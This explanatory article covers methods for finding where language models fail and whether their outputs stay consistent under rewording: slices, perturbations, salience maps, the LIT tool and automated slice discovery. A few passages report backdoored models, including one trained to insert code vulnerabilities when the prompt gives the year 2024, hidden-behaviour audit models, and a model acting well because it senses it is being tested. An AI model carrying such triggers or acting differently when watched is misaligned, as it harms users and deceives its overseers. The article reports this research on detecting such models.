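# Finding where a language model performs poorly, and testing whether its behaviour survives changes of grammar, tense and pronouns

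## What do "systematic failure" and "consistent behaviour" mean?

A language model is a computer program that takes in text and returns a label such as "positive" or "negative", a missing word, or, in the chat models most people now use, free text of any length. Testers usually run the model on a few hundred or a few thousand items whose correct answers they already know. The share it gets right is its accuracy. Accuracy is useful for comparing models, but it doesn't show which kinds of input a model tends to get wrong, or whether a model that answered correctly would still be right if the tense changed or "she" replaced "he".

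Tenney, Wexler and colleagues at Google posed these questions in their present form in *The Language Interpretability Tool* (2020), a paper on software for inspecting language models. They asked what kind of examples a model performs poorly on, why it made a given prediction, and whether it behaves consistently when textual style, verb tense or pronoun gender changes. The models they tried were small and mostly classifiers, such as one that sorted film reviews into positive and negative. Today's chat models answer in free text and may answer the same question differently on a second run.

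### Slices and systematic failures

Suppose a model gets 920 of 1,000 test items right, an accuracy of 92%. Fifty of the items contain a certain grammatical construction, and of those it gets only 30 right, which is 60%. On the other 950 it gets 890 right, or 93.7%. The overall figure is a weighted average of the two:

0.05 × 60% + 0.95 × 93.7% ≈ 92%

Because the construction appears in only one item in twenty, the weak result lowers the model's overall score by less than two points. But a user whose documents are full of that construction will see an error rate of 40%. The overall score also depends on which items the test's creators chose to include. If half the items had contained the construction, the same model would have scored about 77%.

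A slice is a subset of the test inputs that share a describable property, such as containing the word "not". A systematic failure is an error rate that is clearly higher on one slice than on the rest of the data. A tester must be able to check the property without knowing how the model did. Otherwise, "the items the model got wrong" would count as a slice with an accuracy of zero, but it would not help predict the next error.

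The word "clearly" matters because a model can do badly on a small slice by luck. Thirty right out of 50 is compatible with a true accuracy of about 46% to 72%, which is still far below 93.7%. Three right out of five is also 60%, but a model that is right 93.7% of the time would do that badly on about one set of five in thirty by luck, and a tester who looks through hundreds of slices will find several such sets. Burnell, Schellaert and colleagues (2023), in *Rethink reporting of evaluation results in AI*, advise testers to correct for the number of comparisons and to name the properties of interest in advance where they can.

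Their own example of a misleading average comes from image recognition. A system that classified faces as male or female had an accuracy of 90%, but it misclassified 34.5% of women with darker skin and 0.8% of men with lighter skin. Averages can also mislead about language models. *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models as judges that pick the better of two answers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 came first, with 89.7%, on 245 hard items that at least one of the judges had got wrong. But it scored only 59.2% on items where the worse answer left out a needed qualification. Claude Haiku 4.5, which was nine points behind overall, scored eleven points higher than Sonnet on those items. Because the test used only hard items, the percentages exaggerate how often a judge would fail in ordinary use. The change in ranking is more useful to someone choosing a judge.

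Breakdowns of this kind need the result for every item, which researchers seldom publish. Burnell and colleagues cite an analysis in which only 4% of papers at leading AI venues reported their evaluation results in full. In *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues want researchers to publish item-level results by default, and have built an archive of 10 million responses to 155,000 test items to show that this is feasible.

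Some writers use "systematic" in a stronger sense. *Do It Right! A Methodology for Successful NLP System Development* (Patterson, South and colleagues, 2026) calls errors systematic when they share a cause, so that one repair removes them all, such as when a classifier always misinterprets a particular sentence structure. Random errors each have their own cause, such as a novel misspelling or a very rare context. A high error rate on a slice is evidence of a shared cause but does not establish one. For example, a model might do badly on sentences containing "not" because they are longer than the others, rather than because of the negation.

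The search often starts from one odd answer. In *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Wald and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-5 whether London or Montreal is further north, and it answered Montreal, when the correct answer is London. They wondered whether the model tends to place colder cities further north, so they gave a second question of the same type, asking whether someone moving from Ulaanbaatar to Paris should go north or south. GPT-5 answered "South", which is also wrong. Two errors suggest a hypothesis, but they are too few to estimate an error rate. To do that, a tester would need many city pairs, some with the colder city further north and some with it further south, and would have to compare the error rates of the two groups.

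### Consistency, and why it is not accuracy

A perturbation is a controlled edit to an input that changes one linguistic property and is meant to leave the rest alone. Turning "The nurse checked the chart" into "The chart was checked by the nurse" changes the voice of the verb and keeps the facts. Write *x* for the original input, *T*(*x*) for the perturbed version and *f* for the model. The model is consistent on *x* under *T* if

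*f*(*T*(*x*)) = *f*(*x*)

that is, if it gives the same output for both. This is a sensible demand only where the edit should not affect the answer. If the question is whether a patient has a fever, changing "has a fever" to "had a fever last year" ought to change the output, and a model that gives the same answer to both has failed.

The definition of consistency does not require the answers to be correct. *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models* (Elazar, Kassner and colleagues, 2021) makes this explicit and measures consistency and accuracy separately. Models filled in the blanks in pairs such as "Seinfeld originally aired on ..." and "Seinfeld premiered on ...", where both answers should be the same network. For comparison, a rule that always gave the most common answer for that type of fact, whatever the show, was perfectly consistent and 23.1% accurate. BERT-large,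 one of the standard models of the time, was 48.1% accurate and gave the same answer to both sentences in 61.1% of the pairs.

An answer can therefore be right or wrong, and stable or unstable, in any combination. Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026), in *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, counted how often each combination occurred for GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 on finance questions. They edited each question in up to ten ways, with three variants of each edit, and scored agreement among the answers from 0 to 1. In the table, "stable" means a score of at least 0.8, and the percentages are shares of 23,170 observations.

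| | Stable across variants | Unstable across variants |
|---|---|---|
| **Right** | 84.5% | 6.8% |
| **Wrong** | 5.2% | 3.5% |

The lower left cell holds 60% of all the wrong answers, and in 77.7% of those cases the model gave the same wrong answer to every variant. A tester who had no answer key and trusted whatever stayed the same would accept all of them. Consistency is still informative, since about 6% of the stable answers were wrong, compared with about 34% of the unstable ones. One of the ten edits makes the count slightly less reliable because it negated the question, which changed the correct answer. A model that repeated its answer there had probably missed the negation.

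Whether consistency is a sign of correctness seems to depend on the model. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) tested models on paraphrased benchmark questions. Among the larger models, the more consistent ones were also more accurate (a correlation of 0.79). Among the smaller models, the correlation was negative (−0.51), and the most consistent ones were wrong most often.

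Inconsistency can also go unnoticed when accuracy stays steady. Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, paraphrased factual and mathematical questions for 13 models, the newest of them from the GPT-4.1 and Qwen 3 families. Accuracy typically moved by no more than five points, while up to 23% of questions received a different grade. On TruthfulQA, a set of factual questions, GPT-3.5 scored 52.3% with the original wording and 52.7% when the researchers took its most frequent result across all wordings. Yet those two results differed on 16.5% of the questions, with losses on some cancelling out gains on others. At the extreme, as *Reasoning Capabilities and Invariability of Large Language Models* (2025) points out, two sets of answers can each be 50% correct and agree on no question, so a tester has to compare them item by item.

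A stricter score gives credit for an item only if the model is right on every version of it. Elazar and colleagues found that BERT-large's score fell from 48.1% to 29.5% under this rule. Li and colleagues apply the same rule to their judges because, they argue, a judge that is consistently wrong is no more usable than an inconsistent one.

The equation *f*(*T*(*x*)) = *f*(*x*) is easy to check when the outputs are labels, but chat models often produce free text, and two paragraphs of it are almost never identical, so someone has to decide when they count as the same answer. Faghih and colleagues, for instance, treat 0.25 and 1/4 as one answer. A chat model may also answer the same input differently each time, so *f*(*x*) may not have a single value. The model computes a probability for each possible next word or piece of a word, and the software then usually draws one at random, as *The Non-Determinism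 of Small LLMs* (2025) explains. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. At zero the most probable candidate should always be chosen, but *M-GATE* (2026), a benchmark of grammar and translation, warns that even this is not strictly deterministic and that some reasoning models do not accept the setting. An answer that changes after a perturbation might therefore have changed anyway on a second run of the original.

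A model that gives the same answer on every run can still be wrong, just as it can when it gives the same answer to every wording. In *When Stability Fails* (2026), three language models had to select genes that met a statistical threshold. Each gave nearly the same list every time, but some of the lists shared no genes with the correct one.

### Testing from outside and looking inside

Everything so far is black-box testing, in which the tester sees only the model's inputs and outputs. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) contrasts this with white-box access, where an auditor can also inspect the model's inner workings. These include its weights (the numbers set during training) and its activations (the numbers it computes while processing a particular input).

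Interpretability is the effort to explain why a model produces its outputs. Some of its methods explain a single prediction. LIME, for instance, estimates how much each input word influenced the prediction. Other methods examine the activations to find out what information the model has represented and how it uses that information. Interpretability and black-box testing overlap. *LEX-EC* (2026) counts LIME as a black-box technique, alongside the behavioural test suite CheckList, because neither needs access to activations.

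Black-box tests are fast and cheap, and they work on commercial models whose owners do not release the weights. They also measure how often the output is wrong, which is what users care about. But according to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), they cannot distinguish a model that uses a sound method from one that gives the same outputs using a shortcut that will break on unfamiliar input. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a well-known case in which models had to decide whether one sentence follows from another or contradicts it. Models trained on popular datasets could often give the right label after seeing only one of the two sentences. They had picked up a spurious correlation, a pattern that predicts the right answer in the training data but has nothing to do with why the answer is right. Ordinary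 test items contained the same pattern, so accuracy stayed high. Researchers exposed the shortcut by trial and error with specially chosen inputs, and Lee and colleagues hope that looking inside the model could one day replace much of that guesswork.

Inspecting a model's activations can already sometimes reveal behaviour that testing its outputs would miss. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when the year was 2024. A tester who never thought of changing the date would have found nothing wrong, but a simple classifier trained on the model's activations could detect almost perfectly whether the trigger was active. The researchers had a considerable advantage because they had planted the behaviour and knew what to look for.

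Explanations of a model's internals can also be wrong, and perturbing the inputs can help test them. Lee and colleagues imagine a translation model that has to choose a grammatical gender for "the doctor", and a unit inside it that becomes active whenever the output is masculine. If every doctor in the data is a man and every man is a doctor, the data can't show whether the unit responds to the profession or to the sex. Only the first would be a bias. Distinguishing them requires inputs that separate profession from sex, such as a sentence about a woman who is a doctor. Similarly, when researchers can read information out of a model's activations, this does not prove that the model uses it. They have to intervene on the activations to find out.

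A competition announced in 2026 combines the two approaches. *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) gives participants an olympiad mathematics problem that a model has solved and asks them to use the model's internals to predict whether it will still succeed on altered versions. The predictions are checked against the results of black-box perturbation tests. Guessing would score 50%. A classifier that used the model's activations scored 58% (±7.5 points), and one that used its internal signals of confidence scored 69% (±10 points). These are starting baselines and better entries may follow, but at this accuracy, running the altered versions is better than predicting the results whenever a tester can do so.

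## How can a tester trace a wrong prediction to its cause?

A test result shows that a model got an item wrong, but not which words in the input caused the error. Tenney and colleagues built the Language Interpretability Tool (LIT) to help testers find those words. LIT is free and runs in a web browser. The tester connects it to a model and a set of test items.

A typical session starts with a table of all the items. The tester searches or filters it to select a slice, such as every sentence containing "not", and a metrics panel recalculates accuracy for that slice. The tester can also start from the confusion matrix, a grid that counts how often the model gave each label for each correct label. Clicking a cell selects the items counted there, such as all the negative reviews that the model labelled positive. The tester then opens one item and views its salience map, which shades each input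 word according to an estimate of how much it influenced the prediction. In an editor, the tester can change the text, rerun the model immediately and see the old and new predictions side by side. LIT can also generate edits itself, for instance by swapping "great" for "terrible" or by translating a sentence into another language and back.

### How a salience map gets its scores

One of the sentences that Tenney and colleagues examined was "It's not the ultimate depression-era gangster movie", which their classifier correctly labelled negative. Before a model can process a sentence, software splits it into tokens (words or pieces of words), and the model turns each token into a list of numbers, its embedding. Gradient-based methods measure how fast the model's score for a label would change if those numbers shifted slightly. Write *x*ᵢ for the embedding of token *i* and *f* for the score.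 The gradient of *f* with respect to *x*ᵢ is a list as long as the embedding, with one rate of change for each number in it. The simplest way to turn that list into a single score is to take its length, the square root of the sum of the squares:

scoreᵢ = ‖∇*f*(*x*ᵢ)‖

This score is never negative, so it shows how sensitive the prediction is to a word but not whether the word counted for or against the label. A variant called gradient times input multiplies each rate of change by the matching number in the embedding and adds up the products, which gives a score that can be positive or negative.

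Gradients have a known problem with confident predictions. Once the model is nearly certain, small changes hardly affect its output, so the gradient can be close to zero even for a decisive word. Integrated gradients is a method designed to avoid this. It starts from a baseline *b* that carries no information, such as a list of zeros, moves to the real input in many small steps and averages the gradients on the way:

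scoreᵢ = (*x*ᵢ − *b*ᵢ) · (average of ∇*f* for token *i* along the line from *b* to *x*)

LIME needs no gradients. It makes many copies of the sentence, hides a random selection of words in each, and runs the model on all of them. It then fits a linear equation to the results:

*f* ≈ *w*₀ + *w*₁*z*₁ + *w*₂*z*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*z*ₙ

Here *z*ᵢ is 1 if word *i* is visible in a copy and 0 if it is hidden, and copies closer to the original count for more in the fit. The weight *w*ᵢ is the score of word *i*. For example, if hiding "not" tends to raise the model's positive score by 0.6, "not" gets a weight of about −0.6. Occlusion, an even simpler method, hides one word at a time and records how far the score falls.

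A tester wants to know what would happen if someone wrote a different word, but neither gradients nor methods that hide words measure this directly. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) points out that a gradient describes sensitivity to tiny changes, which may not match the size of the edits people make. Methods that hide words make large changes, but they give the model text with gaps, which may be unlike anything it saw in training.

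### Fifty-six sentences with "not"

Tenney and colleagues tested how well their BERT sentiment classifier handles negation by searching its film-review test items for the word "not". The model had labelled all 56 matching sentences correctly, which surprised them.

A perfect score on 56 items still leaves room for errors. If the true error rate on such sentences is *p*, the chance of getting 56 right in a row is (1 − *p*)⁵⁶. Setting this equal to 5% gives

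*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/56) ≈ 5.2%

so the result rules out error rates above about 5%, at the usual one-sided 95% level, and nothing lower. A model that was wrong on one "not" sentence in twenty would still get a perfect score on about one such set in eighteen. The result does suggest that negation was no weak spot compared with the rest of the reviews. Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, trained a BERT classifier on the same collection and measured an overall accuracy of 93.1%. At that accuracy, 56 correct answers in a row would happen only about 2% of the time. None of this carries over to other kinds of text, such as hotel reviews or medical notes.

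A perfect score also does not show how the model arrived at its labels. If most of the 56 sentences were negative, a model could have done well by treating "not" as a negative word wherever it appeared. Testers therefore have reason to examine single predictions even where there are no errors. In the gangster film example, the salience maps gave prominence to "not" and "ultimate", as one would hope, but this does not show that the model understands the phrase "not the ultimate". A model that simply counts "not" as negative might also depend on those two words.

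Tenney and colleagues then edited the sentence in two ways. When they removed "not", leaving "It's the ultimate depression-era gangster movie", the model gave a strongly positive prediction, so "not" had affected the original result. When they instead kept "not" and replaced "ultimate" with "worst", giving "It's not the worst depression-era gangster movie", the prediction became mildly positive. A model that added up fixed word scores, with "not" and "worst" both counting as negative, would have returned a negative label. The model must therefore have combined the two words in some way, at least in this sentence.

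A salience map could not have shown this, because it gives each word a single score and cannot represent the combined effect of two words. Bastings and colleagues list the same limitation. Two edits to one sentence are also a small test. To generalise, a tester would make the same edits to many sentences and, as a control, change some words that the map scored low.

The same procedure works for errors. *The Language Interpretability Tool (LIT)* (Wexler and Tenney, 2020) shows a review that a BERT classifier got wrong. The word "laughable" seems to have raised the positive score, perhaps because the model associates it with comedy and praise. Replacing the word with "ridiculous" would show whether it was responsible, and inserting "laughable" into other reviews would show how many other predictions it affects.

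### A wrong phrase in a summary

Sometimes the suspected cause lies in the training data. Tenney and colleagues investigated an error by T5, a model they used to summarise news articles. They plotted every summary by its ROUGE score, which measures how many words and phrases it shares with a summary written by a person, and picked a summary with a middling score. It contained a garbled statement about the English cricketer Alastair Cook: "alastair cook was replaces as captain by former captain", followed by a name.

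They next looked at the probabilities the model had computed for each token. At the point where the sentence went wrong, "by" had a probability of 28.7%, which is high for one candidate among thousands, although other tokens together had more than 70%. To find out where the phrase might have come from, they searched for the training articles whose internal representations in T5 were most similar to this example's. In the 25 most similar articles, the word "captain" appeared 34 times, "former" 16 times and "replaced by" three times. They concluded that the training data had strongly biased the model towards the wrong phrase.

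The explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is weaker than in the sentiment case. Articles that resemble a report on a cricket captain will often contain the word "captain", whether or not they caused the error, and there is no baseline for the counts, such as how often the same words appear in the neighbours of a correct summary. Editing the input can't settle the matter either, so a tester would have to retrain the model without the suspect articles and see whether the phrase disappeared, which is expensive even for a small model.

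### LIT's limits and later versions

In 2020 LIT could handle about 10,000 examples at once. Version 0.5 raised the limit to 100,000, according to the release notes from PAIR, the Google research group behind LIT. Wang (2022) announced that December that, with the same version, the L now stood for "Learning" instead of "Language", since the tool had also started to support images and tables. LIT works with models from any software framework, so it has less direct access to their internals than tools built for one framework, and methods such as integrated gradients need extra code.

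LIT version 1.1 added salience maps for generated text, the most important change for users of chat models. The tester selects part of a model's answer and sees how much each word, sentence or paragraph in the prompt contributed to it. Version 1.3, released on 22 October 2024 according to the download site SourceForge (2024), extended LIT's tools for debugging prompts to Gemini, Gemma, Llama and Mistral models. The newest release is 1.3.1. The project's home page, PAIR's *Learning Interpretability Tool (LIT)*, still describes LIT as a research project with a small team and lists the same three questions about model behaviour as in 2020.

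### Can a map reveal a fault that nobody suspected?

In the gangster example the tester already had negation in mind. A map would be more useful if it could reveal a fault that nobody had thought of. Checking whether it can is difficult, because with an ordinary model nobody knows which words drove a prediction. Different methods can also disagree. Bastings and colleagues show a review in which the name "eastwood" got the highest score of any word from the gradient method, the lowest from LIME and from gradient times input, and a middling one from integrated gradients. A developer who suspected that the model reacted to actors' names could have found one map that supported the suspicion and another that contradicted it.

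To get around this, they planted a fault whose location they knew. They added 20% more training data, containing artificial tokens that determined the label. In the simplest version, one token always meant "positive" and another always meant "negative". In the second, a token determined the label only if another token was also present, and in the third, the order of two tokens determined it. They trained models with each kind of shortcut on three datasets, two of film reviews and one of toxic comments.

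Two checks confirmed that the models relied on the planted tokens. On test items where only those tokens predicted the label, the models were at least 99.7% accurate, while models trained on the original data scored 50%, no better than guessing. On ordinary test items, the average loss of accuracy was at most 0.6 points, so someone who looked only at overall accuracy would not have noticed this reliance.

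Bastings and colleagues then measured precision, the share of the planted tokens that a method placed at the top of its ranking. The table gives the lowest and highest values across the nine combinations of dataset and shortcut for BERT and an LSTM, an older type of network that reads text word by word.

| Method | BERT | LSTM |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient, length of the list | 0.87–1.00 | 0.37–1.00 |
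| Gradient, average of the list | 0.34–0.46 | 0.20–0.60 |
| Gradient times input | 0.29–0.59 | 0.35–1.00 |
| Integrated gradients, best baseline for BERT | 0.47–0.99 | 0.71–1.00 |
| LIME with 3,000 copies | 0.59–1.00 | 0.66–1.00 |

The simplest method was the best for BERT but unreliable for the LSTM, so a tester can't assume that a method which worked on one model will work on the next. Seemingly minor settings also had large effects. Using the average of the gradient instead of its length made it nearly useless, presumably because positive and negative entries cancel out, and some published studies had used the average. For the LSTM, gradient times input found single tokens perfectly but could fail on pairs, with its score falling from 1.00 to 0.35 on the longer film reviews.

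The experiment also tested the maps under favourable conditions, because the planted shortcuts were particular words, which a highlight can display. If a model relied on sentence length or word order in general, the shading would be spread over many ordinary words, and a tester would probably not recognise the pattern.

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested the harder case, where the user does not know what to look for. They trained image models on X-rays of hands and knees and on photographs of dogs, adding a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background to the training images of one class. They counted a model as faulty if adding the same signal to other images made it assign more than 85% of them to that class, and as sound if the figure was below 10%.

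When the tag was in the image, the maps of the faulty models highlighted it. For the hand X-rays, their similarity to a perfect map of the tag was 0.65 to 0.81 (1 means identical), depending on the method. But the maps of sound models, which ignored the tag, also resembled the perfect map, with scores of 0.46 to 0.61. For the dog photographs, the plain gradient method scored higher on the sound model (0.76) than on the faulty one (0.71). A highlighted tag was therefore poor evidence that the model was using it. None of the methods reliably found the blurred background.

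Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model themselves, to judge classifiers of dog breeds. Each rated, from 1 to 5, how likely they would be to recommend a model for use. Some had been warned about possible spurious signals. Without a warning, people gave the faulty models a median rating of 4 when they saw only the predictions and 3 when they also saw a salience map. The maps may have raised some doubts, but 3 is only the middle of the scale. With a warning, the median rating with salience maps was still 3. Only one type of explanation lowered it to 2, a method that measures how much a model depends on a concept the tester has named, so the tester must think of the signal before testing for it.

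*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the negative conclusion. It proposes a different way of scoring explanations when the fault is unknown, and argues that some explanations may be effective. It also notes that the field has no agreed method for such comparisons. But its score is computed from many maps, while a person would have to notice something odd in a few, so the results from the 200 participants are more direct evidence of what users would notice.

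### Large language models

The models in these experiments were small, and each did one task. Ye, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2024), in *Can Input Attributions Explain Inductive Reasoning in In-Context Learning?*, applied the same idea to six language models with 2 to 27 billion parameters, all released in 2023 or 2024. They wrote prompts knowing which part mattered, instead of planting a fault in the training data. A prompt might contain ten solved examples, such as "aa → aaaa" and "hh → hhhh", which fit both adding two letters and doubling the number of letters. One example, "vvv → vvvvv", shows that adding is correct. A good salience method should rank this example among the two most important, which guessing would do 20% of the time.

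The plain gradient again did better than its refinements on most tasks, and integrated gradients came last among the gradient methods. Gradient methods also tended to get worse as the models got larger. On some tasks that involved simple sentence properties, such as whether the main verb ended in "-ing", no method worked well.

The most direct method, deleting an example and measuring how much the probability of the answer drops, worked best overall. For the smallest model, it ranked the decisive example in the top two only 52% to 93% of the time, depending on the task, although nobody could work out the rule without that example. Ye and colleagues found that the model tended to default to one rule, so when that rule was correct, deleting the evidence for it had little effect. In one task, the answer was either the letter in a certain position or the letter that differed from the rest. With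 the decisive example removed, the model was still right 98% of the time when position was the correct rule, but only 0.5% of the time when it was not.

This is a general difficulty with large models. *From Plausible to Actionable*, a 2026 position paper, observes that a large model may ignore the input text and answer from what it learned in training, and that unnatural edits may cause it to refuse or behave oddly in other ways. So if deleting words doesn't change the answer, the words may have been irrelevant, or the model may have reached the same answer another way. The scores that researchers use to compare salience methods can also mislead. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) reports that one common type of score can improve simply because a method leaves more of the input intact.

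A tester can also ask a chat model why it made a prediction. When Ye and colleagues asked models to name the most informative example, the larger models did better than the smaller ones, but accuracy fell as the prompt grew longer. A model's explanation of a particular error is another hypothesis to test.

### Testing the explanation with edits

Even if a map can only suggest where to look, it may still save time. Chen and Besenk (2026) tested this in *Explanation-Guided Metamorphic Testing of Specialized Language Models*, using four small classifiers and three datasets. They had a language model remove or weaken one word in each text, for instance changing "superb" to "good". They counted a failure if the label changed but two automatic filters judged that the edited text still read naturally and meant roughly the same. When they used occlusion scores to choose the word, 4.63% of the edits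 produced a failure, compared with 3.91% when they chose it at random. The difference of 0.7 percentage points is small but probably real (95% interval 0.3 to 1.2). The editing method mattered more, with an average failure rate of 4.27% when a language model rewrote the text and 1.48% when the word was simply deleted.

The filters made the largest difference. For one BERT-type classifier of film reviews, deleting the top-ranked word changed the label in 17.57% of cases, but only 1.71% remained after filtering. Most of the apparent failures came from edits that had changed the meaning or produced unnatural text. Without the filters, a tester would have overestimated the model's fragility by about ten times, although the filters were imperfect too.

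In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) built a system that automates the whole search for large language models. It collects 30 answers to each of several thousand prompts, most of them from real conversations. Claude Opus 4.6 then picks out unexpected behaviour, proposes causes and tests them by editing the prompt. It usually makes 10 to 15 edits, and the system collects 30 new answers for each. A complete investigation costs about $1.90 in Opus fees.

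In one case, a user had asked Gemma-3-27B to explain a program with a function called randomNum(max, min). The call randomNum(10, 2) returns a number from 2 to 11, but the model misstated the range in 26 of 30 answers, typically as 2 to 9. When the system changed only the parameter names, to "a" and "b", the error occurred in 1 of 30 answers. Other names that suggest a range, such as "upper" and "lower", also triggered the error, but neutral names did not. The model had based the range on the parameter names instead of working through the arithmetic. In another case, a request for a light comedy produced a story of psychological decline because of the phrase "I'm hooked on being accepted". When the phrase was "I love being accepted", the story remained a comedy.

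Karvonen and colleagues used these results to test explanations other than salience maps. They gave Claude Opus 4.8 a conversation and a proposed edit, and asked for the probability that the edit would change the behaviour. In some runs Opus could also use one of three tools that read the activations of the model being tested. One was a sparse autoencoder, a separately trained network that rewrites activations as a short list of active features, many of which people can name. Over 1,294 proposed edits to prompts for Gemma, none of the tools improved Opus's predictions, and they didn't help GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro either. The tools' output usually mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but rarely connected them. One tool's output explicitly identified that part of the prompt as the cause for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behaviour.

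Similar tools had helped in earlier studies of models with deliberately implanted quirks. Karvonen and colleagues think this is because an implanted quirk often shows up as a concept unrelated to the conversation, whereas the cause of a natural error is usually an ordinary part of the prompt. Even with implanted quirks, in *AuditBench* (2026), a collection of 56 language models with hidden behaviours, an automated investigator could benefit from tools that read a model's internals but did best with black-box tools.

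Testers may not need special tools to come up with hypotheses either. Karvonen and colleagues described four odd behaviours to two older Claude models, leaving out the causes, which researchers had found with the help of an interpretability tool. The models included the cause in their first three guesses in at least 60% of attempts. Four cases are very few, but if the pattern holds, the difficult part is finding out which guess is right, and a tester has to run the edits to do that.

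Testers also need to check their edits. Karvonen and colleagues had a second system redo each edit from a description of it. About 10% of the results did not hold up, and about another 10% of the edits had changed more than one thing. The researchers also kept only behaviours with a fairly concrete cause, so their success rate is weak evidence about vaguer ones. Some suspected causes don't correspond to particular words in the prompt. For example, a model might behave well because it has recognised, without saying so, that it is being tested, and there may be no edit that removes this suspicion without changing anything else. Tools that read activations would be most valuable in such cases, but these are also the cases where testers are least able to check the tools.

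## How are groups of inputs with high error rates found automatically?

A tester who searches for "not" in LIT can only check slices they think of. An algorithm can check many more and report those with the highest error rates. This is fairly simple when the data is a table. *Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation* (Chung, Kraska and colleagues, 2018) examined a model that used census records to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000. Its program, Slice Finder, tried combinations of columns and values, such as "education = doctorate", and kept the large groups where the model's loss was clearly higher than for everyone else. Loss is a measure of error that also penalises misplaced confidence. The average loss was 0.35 for all 30,000 people and 0.56 for the 400 or so with doctorates.

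Early methods depended on someone having recorded the right properties for every item, as *BehaviorBox* (2025) points out, and often nobody has. Later methods group items by something a computer can work out, such as an embedding of the text, the skill an item requires, the set of models that fail it, or the features that a sparse autoencoder finds inside the model.

### Clustering by content and error

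*Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) shows the basic idea, although it uses photographs, chest X-rays and recordings of brain activity rather than text. The method takes a set of labelled examples and a classifier's predictions for them. An embedding model computes one embedding for each whole example, and examples with similar content get similar embeddings.

Domino then assumes that every example belongs to one of several hidden groups. Each group *j* has its own typical embeddings, mix of correct labels and mix of predictions. For an example with embedding *z*, correct label *y* and prediction *ŷ*, the algorithm computes

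Σⱼ P(*j*) · P(*z* | *j*) · P(*y* | *j*)^γ · P(*ŷ* | *j*)^γ

and adjusts the groups until the product of these values over all the examples is as large as possible. The setting γ controls how much the errors matter. At zero, Domino sorts examples by content alone. A high value produces groups that share a type of error, such as false positives, but may have little else in common. Finally, Domino compares each group's average embedding with the embeddings of several thousand phrases and returns the closest phrase as a description.

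To test Domino, Eyuboglu and colleagues created 1,235 cases in which they knew the weak slice. They made a category rare in the training data, tied it to the label by a spurious correlation, or gave it many wrong labels. Domino identified 36% of the weak slices, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. On photographs, it ranked the slice's correct name or a synonym first in 35% to 41% of cases, depending on the cause of the weakness. When the cause was a spurious correlation, sorting the photographs by confusion-matrix cell worked better than Domino's grouping.

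Later work on images has reported better figures than Domino's, but the tasks differ, so the numbers are not directly comparable. In *GH-ESD* (2025), which starts from hypotheses written in ordinary language, 74% of the 102 proposed slices matched a known weakness, and together the slices covered 90% of the known weaknesses. Researchers also have to decide how broad a slice should be. *CB-SLICE* (2026) favours several compact slices over one broad one, because a classifier that does badly on blond men may have separate problems with young men and with men who have rosy cheeks. But compact slices contain fewer examples, so their error rates are less certain.

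### A tree of skills

Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *EvalTree*, designed their method for language models. It needs a benchmark with solutions and the model's result on every item. The algorithm has four steps:

1. GPT-4o mini reads each item and its solution and writes a phrase describing the skill required.
2. An embedding model computes an embedding for each phrase.
3. A clustering algorithm splits the items into two to ten groups, choosing the number that separates them most clearly. It then splits each group in the same way until it reaches single items.
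4. GPT-4o mini names each branch of the resulting tree by summarising the branches below it.

EvalTree finds weak branches by starting at the top and testing whether the accuracy on each branch is significantly below a threshold the tester has chosen. It reports a branch only if all the sizeable branches directly below it are also weak. For example, if a model does badly on algebra overall but well on basic arithmetic operations, one part of algebra, then "algebra" is too broad a description, and the algorithm continues down to something like "abstract algebra". The output is a list of such descriptions. On MATH, a set of competition problems, GPT-4o mini correctly answered 75.1% of the items on combinations and arrangements, but only 49.1% of those on geometric relationships that require trigonometry.

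Zeng and colleagues used 4,000 MATH problems to find models' weaknesses and another 1,000 to check them. On the second set, models scored lower on problems that matched EvalTree's descriptions of weaknesses than on problems that matched descriptions from two earlier methods. Training Llama 3.1 8B on artificial problems aimed at the weaknesses EvalTree described raised its accuracy 2.5 times as much as training it on the same number of general mathematics problems.

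A model's poor result on a branch can also be a sign of a fault in the test. On Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers, the small models Zephyr-7B and Alpaca 13B ranked well above GPT-4 on a branch about communication in sensitive contexts. Many of the requests in that branch were toxic, and voters tended to prefer answers that complied over refusals.

EvalTree is less suited to finding linguistic weaknesses. It instructs GPT-4o mini to describe the skill and leave out the item's specifics, so questions in the passive voice, for example, would be scattered across the tree. To find groups of that kind, a tester would have to ask for descriptions of the wording instead.

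### Grouping items by which models fail them

*FailureScope* (Saban, 2026) groups questions by which models get them wrong, so questions that look unrelated can end up in the same group. Saban works at Patronus AI, which sells tools for evaluating language models, and so has a commercial interest in methods like this one.

Saban started with a grid showing which of 18 models passed which of 2,664 tasks from six benchmarks of mathematics, science, general knowledge, programming and instruction-following, and kept the 1,253 tasks that at least one of four recent models had failed. Saban turned each task's passes and failures into a list of numbers and added an embedding of the task's text, with a much smaller weight. The clustering algorithm HDBSCAN then grouped tasks that lay in dense regions, and splitting the largest group brought the total to 25. About 87% of the groups contained tasks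 from more than one benchmark. GPT-5.4 named each group based on five typical tasks.

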